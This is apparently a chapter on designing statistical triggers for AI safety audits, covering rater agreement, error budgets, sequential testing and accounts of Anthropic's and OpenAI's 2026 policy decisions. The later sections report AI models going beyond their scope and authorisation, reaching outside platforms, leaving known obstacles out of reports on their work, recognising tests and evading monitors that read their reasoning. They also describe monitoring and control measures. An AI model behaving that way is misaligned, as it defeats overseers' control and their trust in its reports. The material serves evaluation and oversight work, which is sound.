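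Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains which agreement statistic suits which design. Cohen's kappa is for exactly two judges who both score every item using unordered categories. Fleiss' kappa suits three or more judges, who can differ from item to item as long as each item gets the same number of scores. Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing scores and with graded scales, where a disagreement between 1 and 5 should count for more than one between 4 and 5.

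Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where scores determine deployment or compliance. In the example above, alpha is also about 0.49, which is below all three minimums. Even perfect agreement between judges would not guarantee that harmful mistakes are rare.

In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. But an audit report that omits such a measure gives readers little idea of how much the scores depend on the judge.

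Judges can also agree on a wrong answer. Epstein describes a question in a separate medical benchmark on which eight AI systems gave the same incorrect answer, and an AI that checked the answer key agreed with them rather than with the official source. A panel of similar models would have agreed on the wrong answer too. The judges' own doubts may not reveal such errors. In the wargame, none of the 1,511 individual rulings by panel members was "not sure", and the spread of the panel's views did not predict which outcomes would differ from the fixed rule. Evaluators should therefore choose some cases for human checking at random instead of relying on the AI judge to identify the difficult ones.

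### A scoring procedure

The following procedure applies these findings to the 300 final attempts in the specimen cyber protocol. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Test the rubric on practice runs.** Two people independently score 100 attempts at the practice networks, including some that partly succeeded. If their kappa is below 0.80, they discuss the disagreements, clarify the rubric and score a new batch. They freeze the rubric before opening the final networks.

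2. **Use a program where a program is enough.** It can record whether the model gained administrator control. A judge then decides how the model did so and whether the method counts. The evaluator reports which parts of the result depend on the judge.

3. **Score every run twice with the same judge.** The second scoring uses a new random order and does not show the first scores. An AI judge can do this for all 300 attempts, while a person might repeat 60 of them some days later. The evaluator reports the share of scores that changed.

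4. **Have another person score a sample blind.** This person scores 60 randomly drawn attempts without seeing the earlier scores or the running total, and where possible without knowing the model's name. They also score every apparent success, because one could decide the audit. A third person resolves disagreements and writes down the reason.

5. **Calculate agreement before resolving anything.** The random 60 provide the estimate, and the evaluator lists the results for the extra cases separately. If both judges mark all 60 as failures, kappa cannot be calculated, so the report should give the full counts as well.

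6. **Classify odd runs before computing the result.** Reviewers apply the exclusion rules without knowing how each decision would affect the verdict. They check a sample of ordinary successes and failures as well as the runs that somebody flagged.

7. **Show the result under every defensible rule.** A rule is defensible if a careful evaluator could have chosen it before seeing the data. The protocol should name the main rule and the alternatives, so that nobody can later add or drop one to make the result look firmer or weaker than it is.

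Suppose the reviewers find 4 attempts, across 2 networks, in which the model gained control by exploiting a fault in the simulation. The model refused the task in 12 other attempts and failed in the remaining 284.

| Rule | Attempts counted | Successes | Networks taken | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited faults count as failures (main rule) | 300 | 0 | 0 of 10 | Not refuted |
| Leave out exploited faults | 296 | 0 | 0 of 10 | Not refuted |
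| Leave out exploited faults and refusals | 284 | 0 | 0 of 10 | Not refuted |
| Exploited faults count as successes | 300 | 4 | 2 of 10 | Refuted |

The verdict depends on how exploited faults are treated, but not on how refusals are. The evaluator can repair the simulation and rerun all 60 attempts at the two affected networks, since the fault may also have influenced attempts where nobody noticed it. The original four attempts should stay in the published record. If there is no time for a rerun, the report should give both verdicts and state which rule leads to each.

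## Setting the numerical trigger: thresholds, error rates and repeated tests

Evaluators need a trigger to connect the score from a set of runs to an action, such as stopping the model. The trigger needs six parts.

In this invented example, an AI agent handles a company's e-mail. A run fails if the agent sends a confidential file to an outside address that the user did not authorise. The developer and the evaluator agree that they must stop an agent that fails in 1% of runs and may release one that fails in 0.1%. The error rates are calculated from this scenario.

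| Part | Specimen text | What someone can decide later if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The share of runs, on tasks drawn at random from an agreed pool, in which the agent sends a confidential file to an unauthorised address | Whether a message that a filter blocked at the last moment counts |
| Threshold | 1% | How often is too often |
| Required certainty | The 95% upper confidence limit must be below the threshold | Whether to allow for luck in the sample |
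| Action | Withdraw the agent from all use, inside the company as well as outside | Whether a warning to users is enough |
| Deadline | 24 hours after the last run | Whether to wait until after the launch |
| Responsible person | The head of deployment, by name | Whose job it is, and so whether anyone does it |

A trigger worded only as "stop the agent if it fails in 1% of runs or more" lets the evaluator choose which failure rate to compare with the threshold, and that choice can decide the verdict. If the agent fails once in 300 runs, two evaluators can follow this wording and reach opposite verdicts. One divides 1 by 300, gets 0.33% and passes the agent. The other calculates how high the true rate could plausibly be, gets an upper limit of about 1.6% and stops it.

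Leaving out items further down the table has a similar effect. Without a deadline, a developer can accept the verdict and keep using the agent for weeks, which is why operating rules for nuclear plants set a limit in hours for some repairs. Capability thresholds in developers' own policies often don't even specify the measurement.

### Two plans for one threshold

The evaluator has to turn the 1% threshold into a number of runs and a maximum number of failures allowed before the trigger fires. Here are two ways to do it.

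| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 300 | 1,000 |
| Stop the agent at | 1 failure | 5 failures |
| Chance of passing the bad agent (fails in 1% of runs) | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Chance of stopping the good agent (fails in 0.1%) | 25.9% | 0.4% |

An agent that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Under Plan A this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, for the bad agent and 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74.1%, for the good one. Under Plan B the evaluator adds up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 failures:

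P(pass) = Σ C(1000, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(1000 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 4.

The two errors harm different people. Passing a bad agent mainly harms the people whose files leak, who usually had no say in the test. If the evaluator stops a good agent, the developer loses a launch and its customers wait. Plan A protects the public about as well as Plan B but is much worse for the developer, since it would stop a good agent in about one audit out of four. The developer therefore has a strong reason to pay for the extra 700 runs, and a protocol could let it choose between the two plans before testing starts.

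Both calculations assume that runs are independent draws from the work the agent will do. Suppose the bad agent always fails on 1% of tasks and never on the others. If the evaluator gives it 300 different tasks, the figures hold. If the evaluator draws ten tasks and runs each one 30 times, the bad agent passes about 90% of the time, because the ten tasks usually include none that it fails. The trigger should therefore specify the number of tasks as well as the number of runs.

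This method is impractical for very low thresholds. After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, an approximation that also appears in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on certifying software. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. A mathematical proof that the program is safe on all but a thousandth of its inputs would reduce this to three million, but nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a large language model.

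### Who has to prove what

Plans A and B apply the same rule with different numbers of runs. The agent passes only if the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is below 1%. An agent with no failures in 300 runs passes, with an upper limit of 0.99%. In 1,000 runs, an agent with four failures passes, with a limit of 0.91%, but one with five does not, because its limit is 1.05%. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the agent stays out of use until the data show that it is safe enough.

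A trigger could instead put the burden of proof on the evaluator by stopping the agent only if the 95% *lower* limit is above 1%. With 300 runs, that would take at least seven failures. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then go ahead about 97% of the time, although the threshold and confidence level are the same as before.

The choice also changes what each side gains from a short test. If the developer has to prove safety, ten runs can never be enough, so the developer has a reason to grant more time. But a developer can make a stop less likely by limiting access if the evaluator has to prove danger. This is a practical concern when test windows last only a few days, as Astra's did. The upper limit is the better one to compare with the threshold when a failure could seriously harm outsiders. The lower limit makes more sense when stopping is itself costly and the failure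 is easy to reverse, such as an agent filing messages in the wrong folder.

One to six failures in 300 runs prove neither safety nor danger at this level of certainty. Under Plan A, any such result is a reason to stop. The alternative is to add a third verdict for these results and decide beforehand what action it requires.

### Acceptance sampling in factories

Manufacturers and their customers have bargained over the same two errors since at least the Second World War. A customer who buys light bulbs in lots of several thousand can't test them all, so an inspector tests a random sample from each lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the result. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the usual sampling tables to American military work in the 1940s. The armed services combined them into one standard in 1950, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted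 a version in 1974 as ISO 2859.

The two sides first agree on an acceptable quality level, the highest average share of defects that counts as satisfactory. The producer wants a plan that nearly always accepts lots at this level. The consumer picks a worse level, at which the plan should almost never accept a lot. In the e-mail example, these levels are 0.1% and 1%. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good lot the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

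The tables then give a sample size, an acceptance number and a rejection number. In the simplest plans the two numbers are consecutive, such as 4 and 5 in Plan B, so the inspector has nothing to decide after counting the defects. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) also provides for double sampling. If the first count is between the two numbers, the inspector takes a second sample of the same size and compares the total defects from both samples with a second pair of numbers.

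An audit could use the same design. Under Plan C, the evaluator would run the e-mail agent 500 times, pass it if it never failed and stop it at five failures. With one to four failures, the evaluator would run it another 500 times and pass it only if the total was four or fewer. The bad agent would pass 3.2% of the time, and the evaluator would stop the good one about 0.4% of the time, so Plan C would be almost as accurate as Plan B. But the good agent would need only about 700 runs on average, because it would usually pass after the first 500.

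The industrial standards also adjust inspection according to the results of earlier lots. Inspection starts at a normal level. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the inspector moves to a tightened level when two lots fail within five or fewer consecutive lots, and returns to normal after five lots in a row are accepted. If five lots fail under tightened inspection, sampling stops. Under the American standard, it cannot resume until the producer has corrected the problem. Producers with a good record receive lighter inspection, and ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) adds a procedure for skipping randomly chosen lots from producers that qualify.

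The rules are meant to influence the producer as well as sort the lots. ISO's 1999 edition explicitly refers to the "economic and psychological pressure" of having lots rejected. The military standard excludes resubmitted lots from the counts of acceptances and rejections used for switching, so a producer cannot return to normal inspection by resubmitting the same rejected lot until it passes.

Lots from one production line resemble each other much more than successive AI models do. ISO intends its switching rules for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. The rules don't apply to isolated lots, which have a separate standard (ISO, 2020). Monthly updates to an agent might form a series, but a new flagship model is closer to an isolated lot. The military standard also excludes acceptable defect levels below 0.01%, so it doesn't help with very rare failures. Even with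 the tables, ISO accepts that choosing a suitable plan takes experience and judgement.

### Testing until the model passes

An error rate of 5% applies to one test. If the developer of the bad agent can ask for five fresh tests under Plan A, the chance that the agent passes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.049)⁵ = 22%.

If a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing each independent test, its chance of passing at least one of 14 tests is slightly more than half. This can happen without anyone cheating, since the developer may sincerely believe that the first failure was a fluke and ask for another try.

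If the model is unchanged, the evaluator can keep a register of every test and pool all the runs. Five tests of the bad agent would produce about 15 failures in 1,500 runs, so one clean set of 300 would no longer be convincing. But developers usually change something before they resubmit a model. If each new version still fails in 1% of runs, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is again 22%, and the evaluator cannot simply pool the runs, because the versions are different.

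An error budget deals with this by setting one limit for the whole series of tests and dividing it among them. When a developer withdraws and resubmits an AI deployment, *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) treats the repeated tests as one family and describes a schedule that halves the allowance each time. With a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the total never exceeds 5% however many times the developer resubmits. For the e-mail agent, the first test would require 368 clean runs and the fifth 643.

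This approach would also stop some good agents. If the rule allowed no failures, even an agent that fails in only 0.1% of runs would be stopped by the fifth test about 47% of the time. A plan with more runs and a higher tolerance, such as Plan B, would make this less likely. The protocol also has to state when a new budget begins. If any change to the model starts a new budget, a developer can reset it with a trivial update. It would be safer to attach the budget to the product and allow a new one only when the developer can show what it has done about the failures.

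Another schedule, called alpha-investing, gives the tester an error allowance. Each test risks some of it, and each certification adds some back. The method keeps false certifications rare relative to all certifications, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping the chance of even one below 5%. It suits a laboratory screening thousands of harmless hypotheses better than it suits a regulator, because passing a series of harmless models would build up an allowance for a lenient test of a dangerous one. *Conformance as a Distribution* also considers a regulator that sets one allowance per company and lets the company divide it among its deployments. The overall error guarantee holds however the allowance is divided. But the guarantee counts all false certifications equally, regardless of the harm each could do, so the regulator would want to cap the share that any high-risk model can use.

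### Looking at the results midway

Repetition can also happen within a single test. Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 runs but checks the results after 300, 500, 650, 800 and 1,000, and passes the agent as soon as the 95% upper limit drops below 1%. Each check alone would pass the bad agent less than 5% of the time, but the full procedure passes it about 10% of the time because the agent has five chances to pass by luck.

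Medical researchers call such a check an interim analysis. If they test for a difference five times, at equally spaced points in a trial, and use the usual 5% level each time, a treatment with no effect has about a 14% chance of producing a "significant" result at least once. But waiting until the end can also be wrong if patients in the comparison group are dying for lack of a treatment that works.

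In 1979, the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution that is still common. The limit is very strict at first and loosens as data accumulate. With five looks, researchers may stop at the first only if the *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, is below about 0.000005. The limits for the later looks are about 0.001, 0.008, 0.023 and 0.041. The overall error rate stays at 5%, and the limit at the final look is only slightly stricter than the 0.05 used for a single test.

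Trials often have an independent data monitoring committee that sees interim results hidden from the researchers and the sponsor. Committees usually treat the pre-set stopping limit as strong advice rather than a binding rule. They may continue past it to learn about long-term side effects, or recommend stopping because of a harm it doesn't cover. Announcing a benefit before the results reach the limit for benefit raises the chance of a false claim, but continuing the trial past that limit does not. An audit protocol could similarly let a committee ask for more runs at any time but forbid it to pass a model early.

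Stopping on a good result can also exaggerate the effect. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment, divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was on average 0.71 times that in the other trials. If the other trials found that a treatment cut the risk by 20%, the trials that stopped early would typically report a cut of about 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the other trials showed no significant benefit.

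The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other outcome events. Once Bassler and colleagues took the number of events into account, having a formal stopping rule made no detectable difference. This suggests that writing down a stopping rule is not enough to make the estimate accurate, although the rule can still serve its purpose of limiting false claims.

Several statisticians objected to the comparison. Berry, Carlin and Connor argued that sorting trials by whether they stopped early means sorting them by their results, much like moving patients who recovered into the treatment group and then concluding that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that even with an unbiased procedure, some trials overestimate the effect and others underestimate it, and the ones that overestimate it are those that stop early. In their view, leaving these trials out of a review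 would create the bias that Bassler's team feared. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied by citing their other comparison, between the trials that stopped early and all trials, including those that stopped early. That ratio was 0.85, so the exaggeration was smaller but still present.

The critics are right that 0.71 does not measure a flaw in the stopping rules. But someone reading a single trial that stopped early should still expect the true effect to be smaller than the reported one. An older simulation by Hughes and Pocock (1988), *Stopping rules and estimation problems in clinical trials*, is consistent with both positions. The typical bias across all trials was small under planned interim analyses, larger in the trials that stopped early, and dramatic when researchers kept checking for significance without a plan.

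In a safety test, the welcome result is a low failure rate, so the bias works in the opposite direction from the one in medicine. An evaluator who stops as soon as the record looks clean will tend to understate how often the model fails. Stopping early on a bad result is safer. Under Plan B, the evaluator can end the test at the fifth failure because later clean runs cannot cancel it, although the failure rate measured at that point will tend to be too high. The audit report should therefore give the stopping rule next to the rate. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, researchers who stop early should also disclose who made the decision and what part the funder played. *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005) found that such trials often left out relevant information about the decision.

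### Limits that hold whenever the evaluator stops

Planned looks are awkward for AI audits, where an evaluator may want to follow up a suspicious result immediately. Newer methods let the evaluator check the results after every run and stop at any time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes them as a form of betting. The evaluator bets against the claim that the model is dangerous, at odds that would give no expected profit if the claim were true. A large profit is therefore evidence against the claim.

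In the e-mail example, start with $1 and bet against "this agent fails in 1% of runs or more". Each clean run multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, a gain of about 0.9%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, so nine-tenths of the money is gone. If the agent really fails in 1% of runs, the average result of a bet is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.001/0.01) = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1,

so nobody can expect a profit. The chance of *ever* reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, regardless of how often the evaluator looks. The trigger can therefore pass the agent when the money reaches $20 and still keep the chance of a miss at or below 5%.

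An agent with no failures passes after 332 runs, compared with 299 for a fixed-length test. One failure delays the pass to run 587. The good agent would need about 445 runs on average, well below Plan B's 1,000, and no valid test could lower that average much. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents after changes, gives a formula for the smallest average number of runs that any valid test can use, which is about 393 for the e-mail example with both error rates at 5%.

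Some agents would stay below $20 for a long time, so the protocol still needs a maximum number of runs. With a cap of 1,000, about 4% of good agents would reach it without passing. The evaluator also needs a second bet, against the claim that the agent is safe, to identify the agents whose tests should stop early. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* runs both bets at once and lets the auditor choose the next group of cases based on the results so far. An experienced tester can therefore follow hunches while the error limit still holds.

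All of these plans count a predefined kind of failure. If the e-mail agent never leaks a file but starts deleting messages, the count stays at zero. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the probability that the next output will contain a failure substantially different from any seen so far. This limit also holds whenever testers stop. A protocol could use it as a second trigger that forbids release while testers keep finding new kinds of failure.

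### An error budget in an AI audit

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, built many of these elements into the Discovery Certification Protocol. The protocol is for auditing AI research agents, not for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but its structure applies to both. When an agent produces a good result after a series of experiments, the audit tests whether it needed the experiments or could have reached the same score from what it knew at the start.

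Fresh copies of the agent receive the starting information and any web pages the original agent had read, but none of its experimental results. If even one copy reaches the target score, the claim is refuted. If none does, the auditor calculates an upper limit on the chance that another copy would succeed, and this limit must be below 5%. Plan A uses the same rule with a different threshold.

In their main audits, Ning and colleagues divided a total error budget of 5% among seven checks, giving four checks 0.5% each and three checks 1% each. The check with fresh copies got 1%, which requires at least 90 attempts without a success. The team registered 96, and no copy succeeded in the four audits of this size reported as main results, so the upper limit on the success rate was 4.7% in each. For a threshold of 1%, as in the e-mail example, the same error budget would have required 459 attempts.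 Every audit that starts uses up its allowance, even if nobody finishes it, so evaluators gain no advantage by abandoning an audit that is going badly and starting another.

The rule shares a weakness with Plan A, which is that the more thorough the testing, the more likely the claim is to fail. If fresh copies could reach the score 1% of the time, well inside the 5% threshold, 96 attempts would include at least one success about 62% of the time, and 384 attempts would do so about 98% of the time. Ning and colleagues accept this because one success proves that another route to the result exists. That is reasonable for a claim that something is impossible, but a trigger based on an agreed tolerable failure rate should allow more failures as the number of runs grows.

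The protocol has four verdicts: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. An inconclusive verdict must be recorded with one of two reasons, an incomplete audit or statistics that were too uncertain. Two audits, in which agents studied how to process data on yacht hulls and radar signals, produced one inconclusive verdict for each reason. Both passed the check with fresh copies but did not pass a further check of how much the feedback from experiments had helped.

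For that further check, the team compared two kinds of uninformative feedback in 60 pairs of runs, to confirm that they had the same effect. In the yacht audit, one run altered a protected file, which left 59 usable pairs and an incomplete audit. In the radar audit, all 60 pairs were usable, but the two runs in one pair had different outcomes. The 99% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.095 to 0.129, which went beyond the registered limits of ±0.10. The interval would have been ±0.095 if all 60 pairs had matched, so a single mismatch was enough to put it outside the limits. An evaluator can calculate in advance how likely a good model is to end up with no verdict, and should include more runs if this would happen often.

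Ning and colleagues regained some discretion through the rules for classifying faulty runs. In a third audit, on images of beans, one copy of the agent created an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the main verdict inconclusive under the registered rules. After scoring that stage, the team decided that such a file was harmless and changed the rule, and the audit then passed. They rightly publish both verdicts and call the pass exploratory. But they designed the protocol, ran the audits and judged the results themselves, and no independent authority has approved any of them. The audits are better evidence that software can apply such rules than that the rules would withstand a developer that badly wants to pass.

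### What should follow an inconclusive result

If a trigger covers only "pass" and "stop", the evaluator has to decide how to handle an inconclusive result. The most important thing to settle is whether the model can be released in the meantime. As with the burden of proof, the developer has more reason to help the evaluator finish if an inconclusive result blocks release. For serious harms, the trigger should therefore block release until the evaluator reaches a verdict.

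A hold can be unfair if the evaluator caused the problem, and it could last indefinitely if nobody is required to end it. The trigger should distinguish between causes of the problem and specify who pays for the remedy. For the e-mail agent under Plan C, the clauses might look like this.

| Cause | Next step | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| One to four failures in the first 500 runs | Another 500 runs within five working days, then a final verdict | Developer |
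| The evaluator's simulated mail server crashed | Repair it and repeat every affected run, whatever the result | Evaluator |
| The developer supplied the wrong version | Start again with the right one and charge the first attempt to the error budget | Developer |
| No verdict by the final deadline | Treat the agent as not passed; a new audit needs a new allowance from the budget | Whoever caused the delay |

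Any extra runs have to be part of the plan from the start. Suppose the evaluator begins with Plan A, sees one failure in 300 runs and then agrees to extend the test to 1,000 runs under Plan B's limit of four failures. Despite the extra testing, this is less strict than either plan, because the bad agent now has two ways to pass and its chance of doing so rises to about 7%. Plan C also offers two ways to pass, but the chance stays near 3% because an early pass requires 500 clean runs instead of 300.

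A hold is less suitable for a model that people already rely on. Withdrawing an e-mail agent in the middle of a working day could do more damage than leaving it on for another week with attachments disabled. The trigger can require that restriction when the test is inconclusive and full withdrawal only when the model fails. It should still set a date on which the restriction becomes a withdrawal if nobody has completed the runs, since the developer otherwise has no reason to finish the audit.

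## How triggers in AI companies' own policies have worked

AI developers have written triggers into their own policies since 2023, usually with several of the six parts missing. Company staff then have to supply the missing parts, often as a launch approaches. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they did this, so outsiders can examine whether the company followed a written condition or used its own judgment in each case.

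### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards if a model reached a given level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It also promised to pause development if it did not have the safeguards a model required.

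Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with speeding up work on classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But the policy's thresholds were not as decisive as intended. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, and the company could not establish whether they had passed it, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In these cases the policy specified which safeguards to apply, but the company used its judgment to decide when to apply them.

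Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will grade itself on the goals in a published roadmap, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Its models at the time did not yet require outside review, though the company was piloting it.

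Anthropic's main explanation is that the capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

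Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND wrote that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. The company considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

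Another argument for removing a highly disruptive action from a trigger is that the disruption discourages people from admitting that the trigger has been met. A cautious company can respond to a borderline biology result by installing better filters, if that is all the trigger requires. But if the company must halt work while competitors carry on, everyone with a stake in the next model has a reason to call the evidence insufficient and ask for one more test. A company that does not have to pause might therefore describe its risks more honestly. Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 fits this argument, since the company could implement those safeguards at what it considered reasonable cost.

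Critics can reply that dropping the required pause does not remove the pressure, because a frank risk report can also delay a launch or alarm customers. Outsiders wanted a promise for the cases in which pausing would be expensive. If a company pauses only when it has a comfortable lead, and judges the lead itself, the promise is weakest when competition is most intense. The argument about honesty seems to me a better reason to let someone else decide whether the trigger for an expensive pause has been met than to have no such trigger.

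Anthropic has since slowed down at its own discretion, without any such promise. It delayed training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to "pace the frontier". But in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

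### OpenAI from July to November 2026

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. A later version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks dangerous capabilities in a few areas, including biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates models in each area, and a rating of "High", or the level above it, "Critical", calls for safeguards. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Within months, the Critical level also became relevant, and several decisions arose that no level covered.

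| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | Paused some use and training of its leading models | Judgment, after the Hugging Face breach |
| August 7 | Restricted work on Astra | The Critical threshold, read cautiously |
| August 28 | Restarted its largest training run | Security requirements written during the pause |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | The threshold for the rating, judgment for the safeguards |
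| September | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Judgment |
| Late September | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgment |
| November 17 | Released GPT-6.2 Astra | Thresholds for the ratings, judgment for the release |

The earliest pause followed the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company paused to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, and mentions no threshold that required the pause.

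The evidence about Astra's hacking ability was separate from the breach, although the two overlapped in time. Fortune (2026) distinguishes the training pause, a response to the breach, from the additional security restrictions that followed the early results on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

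This is the clearest case of a written threshold changing what a developer did. But OpenAI's published definition of Critical does not specify how certain the company has to be that a model has reached that level. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule the level out, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, much as an evaluator does by comparing the upper confidence limit with the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof of danger, it could have used the same results to justify several more weeks of unrestricted work.

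When OpenAI made the rating formal on September 1, it described the evidence in some detail. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Since the answers might have been in the training data, the company built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI did not explain how it decided that these results amounted to "many" critical systems.

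The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself then judged that the safeguards were strong enough. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving cyber help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In simulated tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not include the refusal rate that Astra had to reach, so a reader cannot tell whether 85% would have stopped the release. The company also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

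### The 30-minute rule

The most complete trigger OpenAI described that summer applies to single incidents. Under the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects those teams to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

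This rule sets an action and a deadline, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It still has two weaknesses, which are that "likely violation" depends on the monitor and that the rule names teams instead of a person. An hour could also pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause, because OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

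The rule can be so specific partly because a false alarm only pauses one run for an afternoon. The company therefore has less to gain from disputing an alarm than from disputing a model's rating.

### A model held back and a model released

In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It resumed shortly before mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) links the company's caution to several incidents in which test versions of AI models had reached outside platforms. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done.

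A written threshold could cover these faults. An evaluator could count how often a model exceeds its instructions on a fixed set of tasks and forbid release above a certain rate. OpenAI gave no such rate, so its next decision is hard to assess. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, the system card reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet.

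thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the system card, also draws attention to the ratings. GPT-6.2 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, and it is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. It also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI added monitoring and released the model. A High or Critical rating therefore works as a demand for more protection, and the decision about whether the protection is enough remains with the company.

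The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the safeguards by stage. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. Before wider internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. For external release, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. A separate part covers responding to incidents and disclosing them. This arrangement makes sense after a summer in which the trouble arose during testing, before any customer was involved. For each stage to work as a trigger, the company would also need to specify what result keeps a model from moving to the next one.

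### Perplexity as a shared threshold

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI proposed that several companies could base common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for the measure in his essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which also revealed years of the company's internal figures.

Before each token in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the ones that actually appeared probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these numbers:

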